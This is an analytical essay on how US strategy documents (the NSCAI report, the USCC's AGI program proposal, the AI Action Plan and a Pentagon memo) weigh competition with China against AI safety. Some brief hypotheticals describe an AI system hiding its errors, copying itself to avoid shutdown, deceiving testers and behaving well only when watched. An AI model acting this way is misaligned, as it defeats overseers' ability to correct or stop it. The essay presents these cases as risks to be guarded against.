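# How official US strategy documents weigh competition with China against AI safety

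## The three documents and the force they carry

American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) responds to two fears. One is that China will overtake the United States in AI and use it to gain military and economic power. The other is that AI systems will do great harm, whoever builds them. Work to prevent such harm is called AI safety. The two fears favor conflicting policies, because months of testing before a release slow developers competing with China, while skipping the tests to save time makes harm more likely.

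Three official documents bear on that conflict, and none of them is a law. In its final report, delivered in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body, treated delay as a risk to balance against testing. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a permanent body, urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which presents some safety work as a means of winning.

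### Two commissions that can only advise

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set military policy. Chinascope gives the date as 13 August 2018. Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. According to the preface to its *Final Report*, the law required the commissioners to examine national competitiveness, investment, the workforce and data standards, but also the potential risks of military use and ethical concerns. They addressed their advice to the president and Congress.

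Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. Defense One (2021) asked whose values such a group would represent. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, answered that the commission had consulted academics and civil society organizations, and that he had abstained from work on some of the recommendations. The worry is reasonable, since companies that sell AI to the government stand to gain when a commission tells it to buy more, but this does not show that the advice was wrong.

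The commissioners approved the report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In its notice of the meeting, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) had already announced that members reached consensus on the recommendations during January and February. The commission held five public plenary sessions and opened more than 700 pages of draft material to comment, according to the report's preface, which lists transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles. Defense One reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued the commission over its transparency duties, and that a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records.

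The commission's recommendations were not binding, and each would gain legal force only if Congress or the president adopted it. Schmidt and other commissioners said the work of persuading people in power was now beginning, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. To make adoption easier, they attached draft statutes and draft executive orders. Congress had already written several of their earlier recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021.

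The USCC is older and has a narrower brief. Congress created it on 30 October 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. The majority and minority leaders of the House and Senate choose its 12 members and make appointments every two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Streamline Spectrum Allocation, Congressional Report Says* (2026). So the commission belongs to the legislative branch, and the president, who helped choose the NSCAI's members, has no role in choosing the USCC's.

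The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). One hearing covered current and emerging technologies, and the others covered topics such as consumer products, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling. All 12 members voted to approve the report. They agreed that ten of its 32 recommendations matter most, and the AGI program comes first among those ten.

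The members voted unanimously for the report as a whole, and the same vote covered the AGI program and a proposal to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800. The vote shows that no member objected to the AGI item enough to reject the whole report, but it doesn't show how strongly any of them believed in it.

### A White House plan that directs agencies

The Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave three of his advisers 180 days to write a plan, in coordination with other officials, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The advisers had to decide only how to reach a goal the president had set,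 whereas the commissioners of 2021 and 2024 had to agree among themselves on what to recommend.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction ends with the names of Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security). The plan was the work of an administration rather than a bipartisan panel, so there was no vote on it.

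The three advisers describe the plan's contents as "policy recommendations". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, calls the goals nonbinding but notes that the White House directs federal agencies to act on them. Many of the recommended actions begin by naming the agency that is to lead, and the head of an executive department has good reason to treat that as an instruction from the president. A private company has much less reason to do so, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan as applying mainly to government.

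Even inside government, Trump's order takes effect only within existing law and available appropriations, and it gives no one a right to enforce it in court. A plan written under that order can hardly have more force, so anything in it that requires new money or new powers needs Congress to act. A later president can also drop the plan, as Trump did on his first day in office with Biden's main AI order.

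No commission or White House plan can fine a company on its own authority, but a law can authorize fines. In June 2026, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft that would require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft is not binding either, but Congress could turn it into law.

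### Events from 2018 to 2026

- August 2018: Congress creates the NSCAI.
- March 2021: The NSCAI approves its final report and sends it to Congress and the president.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
- November 2024: The USCC recommends the AGI program.
- January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order and, three days into his term, commissions the Action Plan.
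- July 2025: The White House publishes the Action Plan.
- November 2025: The USCC unanimously adopts its next annual report. A new federal body for economic statecraft heads the list of priorities, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.
- December 2025: The administration agrees to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, a decision that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace to months of lobbying by the company's chief executive.
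- June 2026: Trump signs an order that asks developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to submit them voluntarily for federal review before release.
- November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress. Two weeks later the USCC publishes its 2026 report with 30 recommendations. One would require independent security assessments before certain sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports.

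The USCC gives Congress a new list of recommendations every autumn, and its recommendation for an AGI program dates from two lists ago. New lists do not withdraw earlier recommendations, but they compete with them for lawmakers' attention.

### Two losses and three kinds of danger

The argument for speed is driven by the fear of Chinese dominance, which means that China gains a lasting military, economic or political advantage over the United States through AI. A Chinese model that tops a ranking for three months and a lost export contract are both setbacks, but neither amounts to dominance unless the advantage lasts.

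The documents stress different parts of this loss, and a reader could accept one of their claims while doubting the others. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the 2021 report, Schmidt and Work point to China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade and to its use of AI for surveillance and repression. They call the contest one of values as well as technology. The USCC's commissioners write that China wants to displace the United States as the leading global power. The Action Plan describes a prize that is partly commercial, since whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits.

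The other loss is catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a country's institutions. Most things that go wrong with AI are far less severe. Those that might become catastrophic can do so in three ways, each of which needs a different defense.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose. For example, someone with a grudge and some laboratory training might use an AI model to work out how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. The model works as designed, and the fault lies with the user.

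In an accident, nobody wants the harm. Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid, and an ice storm hits that is unlike anything in its training data. The system misreads the sensors and cuts off the wrong lines, so hospitals lose power. The operators didn't foresee this, but they can still switch the system off and run the grid by hand.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, engineers could discover that a system has been hiding its errors and order a shutdown, but the system has already copied itself to machines they cannot reach and keeps running against their wishes.

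Two questions will usually sort a case: whether anyone intended the harm and, if not, whether people can still halt the system. Limits on who may use a model help against misuse but do little about a system that misreads a storm. Thorough testing might catch that error, but it could miss a system that behaves well only while engineers are watching.

The distinction also affects the argument for moving quickly. Schmidt and Work warn that states, criminals and terrorists will mount AI-powered cyberattacks, and they conclude that the country cannot defend itself without using AI of its own everywhere. Fear of misuse by others can therefore be a reason to hurry. It is much harder to argue for haste from the danger that an American system will have an accident or escape human control, because haste would tend to make both more likely. When officials speak of "AI risks" in general, they can leave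 unclear which of these dangers they mean. The introduction to the Action Plan, for example, pairs misuse and theft with "emerging and unforeseen risks", a phrase broad enough to include accidents and loss of control without naming either.

### Reading a trade-off that nobody wrote down

Officials rarely state how much danger they would accept to move faster, but their documents give four signs of it: the order of the recommendations, the money and authority behind each, the conditions on speed, and the omissions. In an invented example, a harbor board fears that a rival port across the bay will take its trade, so it plans to admit much larger ships. Larger ships bring more cargo, but one that runs aground can spill enough oil to ruin the coast.

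The order of proposals in a strategy document is weak evidence of their priority unless the document ranks them. MeriTalk, a news outlet, called the AGI program the USCC's top recommendation. That is the natural reading, but the commissioners' letter says only that the leading ten recommendations matter most and does not rank them against each other. The White House grouped its proposals by subject under three pillars, so the order of its headings is also weak evidence of priority.

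Money and authority are less likely to be assigned by accident. Suppose a harbor board asks for $300 million to dredge and for the harbormaster to have power to buy land, but on oil spills only "encourages" captains to share good practice. Its plan covers both subjects but gives only dredging a budget and a person in charge. The sums in the three real documents are requests, because neither commission can fund its own proposals and the White House needs appropriations. The fair comparison is therefore between the requests for competition with China and the requests for AI safety.

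A condition on speed is a rule that can stop the work. Suppose a harbor board plans to open a channel to large ships in May. It could bar those ships until the pilots have passed a simulator test, which would be a condition on speed. If it instead promised to buy a simulator but opened the channel in May regardless, that may well prevent some groundings, and might even cost more, but no simulator result could delay a ship. A strategy document likewise sets a condition on speed only if some finding would delay the work.

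Omission is the weakest of the four signs. Suppose the plan never mentions oil, although a tanker ran aground across the bay two years earlier. The board may have judged the danger small, assumed that the coast guard would handle it, or not thought about it. Knowing what the board was told to study helps to decide between these explanations. Congress instructed the NSCAI to look at risks and ethics, so a gap there would call for an explanation. The USCC's subject is the economic relationship with China, so its omission of how AI systems fail is easier to excuse, but it becomes harder to excuse once its members recommend that the United States build the most powerful AI system yet.

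## The 2021 commission's argument that delay is also a risk

The NSCAI's commissioners argued that waiting to adopt AI is itself dangerous, because an enemy that already uses AI may attack before the United States can defend itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. Hostile states, criminals and terrorists will use AI in their attacks.
2. People without AI of their own are too slow to stop such attacks.
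3. A government that adopts AI slowly therefore leaves the country more exposed in later conflicts.
4. AI systems that nobody has tested properly will fail, and people will then refuse to use them or pay for them.
5. The government should therefore adopt AI quickly and test it carefully.

The commissioners set out this reasoning in the introduction to the NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), two months before they approved the final text. They had already called adoption "an urgent imperative" in their interim report.

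### Why waiting could be dangerous

The commissioners argue in the draft that enemies will use AI because many military uses need little money and only moderate skill, and anyone can buy most of the hardware. They cite Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over a battlefield until they find a target, against Armenia in October 2020. They also describe Chinese investment in drone swarms to contest American naval supremacy. This part of the argument is strong because it requires only that some enemy will use some AI.

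The commission's argument about speed applies to only some of the uses it proposed for AI. According to the NSCAI draft, AI will cut the time for a decision from minutes to seconds, and no human operator can fend off several machines making thousands of maneuvers a second. In January the commissioners called it "an invitation to disaster" to face any AI-capable adversary without AI. The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* keeps the phrase but applies it to adversaries "operating at machine speeds", which is easier to defend. A missile battery or a computer network may well need a defense that reacts in a fraction of a second, but the commissioners also wanted AI for work that doesn't need such speed, such as scheduling pilot training. For those uses, the draft offers only the weaker argument that antiquated equipment wastes taxpayers' money.

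In the draft, the commissioners write that risk "is inescapable" and that delay "will push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who may have to fight a modern enemy with old tools. "All" is an exaggeration, because a system that the government fields in a hurry may still be in service, with its flaws, twenty years later. But the underlying point is sound, because a safety test has a downside if an attack comes while the test is still running. Neither sentence appears in the executive summary, where the commissioners instead warn that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopt AI faster.

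The commissioners also saw a danger in haste. In the draft they quoted the basketball coach John Wooden's maxim, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that hurrying would backfire if it made Americans lose confidence in AI. In the executive summary they dropped the maxim and asked the government to adopt AI "quickly and responsibly". In January they wrote that unreliable systems would put off operators, organizations and the public, and by March they had added agency leaders and Congress, which would cut off funding.

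How long to test a system depends on the size of the risks on each side. Suppose an air base has bought software that shoots down drones. Without it, there is a 2% chance each month that a swarm gets through, and with it no swarm does. If the base switches the software on untested, there is a 10% chance that it will someday fire on a friendly aircraft, and a proper test would lower that to 2%. Assume the two disasters are equally bad. If the test takes three months, the base should test first, because the delay carries a 6% chance of a successful attack but the test cuts the chance of friendly fire by eight percentage points. If the test takes six months, the chance of an attack rises to 11% for the same reduction in friendly fire, so the base should switch the software on now. Wooden's maxim is consistent with either decision, so the commander can't use it to choose between them.

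### What the commissioners asked for

Most of the recommendations on safety are in two chapters of the final report. The NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* explains that the government's usual test methods cannot show whether an AI system will perform as intended, and that agencies lack common measures of trustworthiness. It calls for an "entirely new type" of testing that continues throughout a system's life, with physical and virtual test ranges. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would supply and update the measures. Engineers would build systems that check their own incoming data and limit the damage when a part fails.

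People would also have to know when to step in. The commissioners note that operators sometimes trust machines too much or too little, so they ask for research on how people and AI systems should pass control to each other. They also want a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security and in every branch of the armed forces. At the time, only the Department of Defense had a dedicated lead, and staff elsewhere typically did the job part-time as volunteers.

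The other chapter, the NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts such weapons if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. The commissioners ask the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They also want research on verifying future arms control agreements and on features that stop unauthorized people from using a weapon. They oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons and favor talks with Russia and China. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a critic calls the recommendations a plan to race ahead on autonomous weapons, but in an "ethical" fashion.

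In the chapter on weapons, the commissioners judge that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, but in the chapter on confidence, they write that traditional test methods fall short. The judgment on weapons looks too confident, because officials who approve a weapon depend on test results. This is a problem even if the commissioners meant that the legal reviews and approval steps are sound and only the technical tools are missing.

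The requests on competition are larger and more precise. Schmidt and Work call $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment", suggest perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, and envision hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. The executive summary proposes doubling the budget for non-defense AI research annually to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021.

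The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were also to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the department, the NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines the term as forces having basic digital skills, and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations, but the definition does not require the software to be reliable.

| | Competition | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $40 billion for federal AI research; perhaps $35 billion for chips; $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | More research funding for security, robustness and test methods, with no sum in the chapter summaries |
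| Deadlines | End of 2021 for readiness goals and a joint network design; 2025 for AI readiness | No date in the summary on justified confidence; the next Nuclear Posture Review for the statement on nuclear weapons |
| Authority | A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president | Responsible-AI officials, an expert advisory body and a review mechanism for high-risk systems |

The deadlines are better evidence than the funding gap, because an official who has a date for fielding AI and none for testing it will usually work on fielding first. The funding gap proves little, since a chip factory costs far more than a test range. Some of the research money would also have gone to safety, because the commissioners wanted federal research to focus more on security and robustness.

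The responsible-AI officials would train staff, give advice, coordinate between agencies and shape purchasing policy, but the chapter summary does not give them the power to stop a system. The closest thing to a check on speed is the review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. A review could delay a launch, but it is unclear from the summary whether reviewers could refuse one. In the chapter on warfare, the commission urges senior defense officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies".

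FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* presents the government's need to field AI quickly as the main message of the commission's report, which runs to more than 700 pages. The commission's press release, which Datanami carried, describes responsible development as a theme that cuts across the pillars of the strategy rather than as a separate pillar.

Congress was slow to fund even the measures for competing with China. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* encouraged appropriators to close the gap between current spending and the level the commission had recommended.

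### Which dangers the commissioners named

Many of the dangers in the report are actions that enemies might take. The NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists propaganda tailored to individuals, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-enabled biotechnology. The last of these is the clearest route to catastrophe. The commissioners warn that AI may let someone engineer a pathogen to be especially lethal or to strike people with a particular genetic profile.

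The commission complains that protecting AI systems from attack has been an afterthought, and cites a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their systems. It recommends red teams, groups of experts who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

The report also covers accidents. The commissioners call current AI systems "brittle", meaning they can work well in familiar conditions but fail at the edge of their competence, which engineers struggle to predict. They also fear that the unchecked use of autonomous weapons could unintentionally escalate a conflict. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* singles out battlefield decision-making as the commissioners' area of concern.

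That fear is in tension with the case for speed, because people who are too slow to fight at machine speed may also be too slow to stop an escalation. The commissioners rely on human authorization, but a commander who switches on an automatic defense at dawn has arguably authorized every shot it fires that day.

In the draft, the commissioners also worry that rigorous testing and an ethical code will not constrain authoritarian states as they constrain the US military. In the final report they say more cautiously that there is "little evidence" of equally rigorous procedures among competitors. But if they are right that untested systems fail and lose their users' trust, a reckless rival will damage its own forces first, so its recklessness is a weaker reason to hurry. An authoritarian government might still order soldiers to use bad systems, and a malfunction could start a war, but these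 risks are at least as good a reason for safeguards against other countries' accidents as for faster adoption at home.

The executive summary does not mention AGI or loss of control. A short entry on more general AI in the NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes the systems built so far as narrow and fundamentally different from people in their abilities. The commissioners want agencies to monitor AI systems as they run, and people to be able to intervene. These measures would help against a system that had begun to escape control, but the commissioners present both as ways to catch flaws and hold people accountable.

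The report was supposed to cover risks, and it most likely has this gap because the commissioners were writing about the AI they could see in 2020. They did warn that forecasting is difficult, noting that five years earlier few people had predicted programs that write prose almost indistinguishable from a human's.

### Adopting AI and building more capable AI

The argument about delay concerns adoption. In the draft, the commissioners expect many of the most important effects to come from using existing algorithms, some of them more than ten years old. A separate argument is needed to show that pausing the development of more capable systems would also push risk onto the next generation.

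When the Pentagon takes two extra years to install a cyber defense, attackers who already have AI tools keep using them against systems without that defense. Delaying a more capable system that nobody has built yet is different, because no enemy has it either. If Americans build it first, an enemy might even get it sooner by stealing it or copying the methods, in which case an American delay would slow both sides. Extending the commissioners' argument to such systems therefore requires believing that a rival's progress depends little on American progress.

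Testing also works differently during development. Engineers can take a finished drone detector to a range and count its mistakes, but they can't do this with a system that doesn't exist yet. Some dangers could also arise while a company is still training a model, before any agency considers buying it. Developers can follow an equivalent of "adopt fast and test" only if they agree in advance which results would make them stop.

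Between January and March, the commissioners shifted some of their emphasis from adopting AI to developing it. At the end of the January draft's introduction, they claim an advantage for "whoever translates AI developments into applications first", which supports quick adoption. In the March executive summary, they write that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which supports quick research as well. Most of their testing proposals, however, concern systems that agencies buy and use, so the proposals would do little to slow a dangerous line of research.

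### Whether testing speeds adoption

The best defense of the commission's balance is that speed and testing conflict less than they seem to. If a drone detector keeps mistaking birds for aircraft, its operators will switch it off, and the Pentagon will have gained nothing by skipping months of testing. A tested detector might arrive later but enter regular use sooner. On this view, testing is part of the fastest route to a usable system, so requiring it causes little delay.

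A later National Academies study for the Air Force gives this view some support. The study reported that the service had integrated AI slowly and only to a limited extent, and cited the commission's point that confidence requires assurance that a system will perform as intended. The study also describes trust and justified confidence as instrumental in winning over users of AI systems.

But slow adoption has other causes too. In their draft, the commissioners blame shortages of skilled staff, poor purchasing rules, inadequate networks and weak data practices, and better testing would not fix any of these.

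The defense also assumes that people's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. The commissioners themselves weaken this assumption when they remark that operators sometimes trust machines too much. An operator who already trusts a system will use it untested, and a test could only slow its adoption or reveal a reason to stop. The assumption is weakest for rare and severe failures, because a system that works every day for three years will have won its users' confidence before it fails disastrously. The claim that testing speeds adoption is therefore plausible for everyday faults, which users notice, but it can't justify testing for catastrophic failures. That justification has to rest on the harm such failures would do, and people who offer it must accept that testing may cause delay.

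### The Department of War's ranking in January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. In one of the memoranda, the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth tells the department under the heading "Speed Wins" to acknowledge that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

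Hegseth does not define alignment. In AI research the word usually means that a system behaves as people intend, and that is the natural reading here. On that reading, the sentence covers accidents and perhaps loss of control. Elsewhere in the memo, though, he uses "align" for making policies consistent with one another, so he could conceivably mean that offices should act before they all agree.

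The 2021 commissioners had asked how much confidence in a machine is enough "in the given circumstance". Hegseth applies one ranking of the two risks to the whole department, whether a program drafts letters or helps choose targets. His strategy covers both kinds of program. One of its seven lead projects would give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, and another would develop AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to a strike.

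Part of the ranking comes from an assumption of war, since Hegseth tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In the earlier air base example, that would mean replacing the 2% monthly chance of attack with a much higher one, which would make almost any test look too slow. This would be sensible in an actual war, but in peacetime it assumes its conclusion, unless war is so close that the higher number is right.

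The memo also changes the status of testing. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" suggests that he thinks testing and certification inhibit them too, though the sentence could also mean that he wants to remove obstacles to testing.

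The commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures were enough to make autonomous weapons safe. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, which would seem to include any of those procedures that rest only on department policy, although the memo does not name any. Hegseth can order changes inside the department, whereas the commissioners could only recommend them.

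The AI in question is also newer. The commissioners were impatient about delays in adopting algorithms that were sometimes more than a decade old. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. If the Pentagon keeps to that schedule, it has at most a month to run its own tests before each deployment. Developers usually test a model before releasing it, but they may not have tested it for military tasks. The distinction between adopting AI and building it also matters less when the department adopts each new model almost as soon as it is released, because the armed forces then get the model's undiscovered flaws along with its new abilities.

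The memo also changes the meaning of "responsible AI". In 2021 the term covered testing, training, risk assessment and accountability. In his paragraph on the subject, Hegseth rejects "ideological 'tuning'" and calls for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The paragraph doesn't mention human control or reliability under stress.

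Hegseth still wants some testing. He calls for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days and rapid updates, which resembles the continuous testing the commissioners recommended. One of the lead projects would speed up simulation. In Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a senior official claims that the department had under-deployed AI. If so, it has reason to learn by using it. Fast updates can repair common faults well, but field experiments find many faults only after the system is in service, which is too late if the fault gets someone killed.

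Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department will measure success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is overstated, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact", which is a kind of performance. But he does not order measures of how often or how badly systems fail. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact, so a system that people use constantly and that fails disastrously once would score well on both until then.

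## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI

The NSCAI mostly wanted the government to use AI that already existed. Less than four years later, the USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which nobody had built. The proposal takes up less than half a page, and its wording is the same in the executive summary of the USCC's report and in the technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*.

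The commission asks Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others. It also asks Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem, which would put orders for those items ahead of almost all others.

The proposal does not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. It also doesn't require any test or review that could delay the work. The contracts are to advance the policy "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", so the only standard is that the program be fast and large enough to secure that leadership.

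### Long contracts and first place in the queue

Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, but a company that builds a large data center needs many years to recover the cost. With multiyear authority, an agency could promise to buy computing power for, say, five years, and the company could borrow against that promise.

The same promise makes the program harder to stop, because the government usually owes a charge if it cancels a multiyear contract early. If engineers found in the third year that a model had been deceiving its testers, and officials wanted to halt the training, the government might have to pay the company to stop unless the contract had a safety clause. Congress could avoid this by releasing each year's money only after the model passes agreed tests, but the commissioners did not ask for that.

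The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The rules give ordinary orders no rating, most defense orders a DO rating, and orders for a few of the most urgent programs the top rating, DX.

Suppose a factory in Ohio can build ten large transformers a month and has enough orders to stay busy until autumn. A hospital has ordered some without a rating, and an Army base has ordered others with a DO rating. A contractor on the AGI program then places a DX-rated order for ten, due in March.

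1. The factory must normally accept the order, because it already sells transformers. It has ten working days to answer.
2. If it can't meet the March date otherwise, it postpones the hospital's order first and then, if necessary, the Army's.
3. It puts the same rating on the steel and copper wire it buys for the job, so its own suppliers must also move that work forward.
4. If another DX order gets in the way, the factory generally fills whichever is due first.

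The contractor pays the normal price, and the hospital has to wait. For a program short of equipment rather than money, getting equipment sooner could be more useful than a larger budget.

But a priority rating works only if few orders have it. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could mean chips, memory, transformers, cooling pumps and fiber-optic cable. If all of them had DX ratings, suppliers would have little guidance on which to make first, and AI orders would compete with the missile programs that also have the Pentagon's DX rating.

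The rules also don't bind foreign suppliers, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In the technology chapter, the commissioners say the United States "and like-minded countries" have the advantage in such chips, so this advantage depends partly on companies that don't have to comply with a DX rating.

### A definition with two thresholds

The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition makes the first redundant, because a system that beats the best person at every task is at least as good as people in general.

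Taken literally, the second condition is also impossible to meet. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, for example, so no machine can surpass a person who already plays it perfectly. The commissioners presumably meant every task that leaves room for improvement, but even that describes what researchers usually call superintelligence, which is far beyond the ordinary idea of AGI.

The difference between the two halves of the definition affects when the race would end. A model might do the work of a competent accountant, lawyer or engineer but fail to match the best mathematicians. Under the first half, the program would have succeeded and officials could stop to study the model, but under the second half they should keep racing. China could also gain a large military advantage from a system that meets neither condition, such as one that finds software flaws better than any person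 but writes poor legal briefs.

The definition also matters for safety. An experienced engineer can check the work of a system that is about as good as she is. If a system surpasses every expert at every task, nobody can reliably spot its mistakes by knowing better, and people would need other ways to supervise it. The harder half of the definition, which is the half that counts, requires such a system, so the proposal would commit the country to acquiring the kind that is hardest to check.

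MeriTalk quoted the definition in 2024 with "usurp" where the commission's published text has "surpass". To usurp is to seize someone's place, so that word would make the definition close to a description of losing control. "Surpass" fits the sentence better and is probably what the commissioners meant. The commission still uses the definition, and *Two Loops*, a staff paper by Luong (2026), repeats it with "surpass".

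### The argument the commissioners did not write down

In November 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for the evidence behind the AGI program. He pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commissioners mention AGI only a handful of times, always where they recommend building it. They never set out an argument, so a reader has to reconstruct one, which takes at least five premises.

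| Premise | What the technology chapter offers |
|---|---|
| AGI is reachable soon | No forecast |
| Whoever has it first tips the balance of power | An assertion about "key technologies" in general |
| China is trying to build it | Evidence of heavy investment in AI, but none of a race to AGI |
| A state-backed program would get there first | Evidence of an American lead, but none that a state program would extend it |
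| The winner can control what it has built | Nothing |

Progress in AI since 2024 has made the first premise easier to believe. But the premise is a stronger claim than it looks, because the commissioners define AGI as machines that beat every expert at everything. A forecast that machines will soon match most professionals is weak evidence of when they will reach that level.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. According to the USCC chapter, whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where there are advantages to being first. The commissioners' own examples do not support this. They credit China with a clear advantage in advanced batteries and electric vehicles and an early lead in quantum communications. The battery lead has made American carmakers dependent on Chinese suppliers, which is a real problem, but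 the commissioners do not claim that it has tipped the balance of power. They also mention that a Chinese supercomputer, the Tianhe-1A, was the world's fastest "for a time", before a faster one overtook it.

The Manhattan Project is a doubtful example of lasting advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. China followed in 1964, through a national program that the commission's report describes in the same chapter.

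A defender of the program could say that AGI is different because it could do research, including research on AI. The first country to have it could then improve it faster than anyone else, so a lead of six months might grow instead of shrinking. This is the strongest argument for the second premise, and the commissioners needed to make it. But it weakens the fifth premise. The rapid improvement that would make AGI decisive would also make it harder to control, because people would have less time to check each version before the next one arrived. Allowing more time for testing would slow the improvement that was supposed to secure the lead.

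On the third premise, the commissioners show that China is spending heavily on AI, including for autonomous weapons and military decision-making, and that its government and companies are developing advanced models. Commissioner Jacob Helberg went further, telling Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely objected that the report contains no evidence of such a race, which is true of the public text. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal (Chan 2026).

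The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says its members received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they could publish. The briefing topics it lists include Hong Kong's security law, Taiwan's new government and China's overhead surveillance, but not AGI, though the list gives only examples. Secret evidence could justify a vote by members of Congress who had seen it, but it gives everyone else no reason to accept the proposal's premise.

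The fourth premise is about what government money would add. The commissioners write that the United States leads in AI models and in total computing power. That makes an American victory more likely, but it also weakens the case for a new program, since private companies built the lead. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is roughly ten times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money.

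Equipment shortages could still hold the companies back. The DX rating might help, but only if the companies are competing with hospitals and factories for transformers and chips. If they are mainly competing with each other, filling one company's order sooner delays another's, and the country gains little time.

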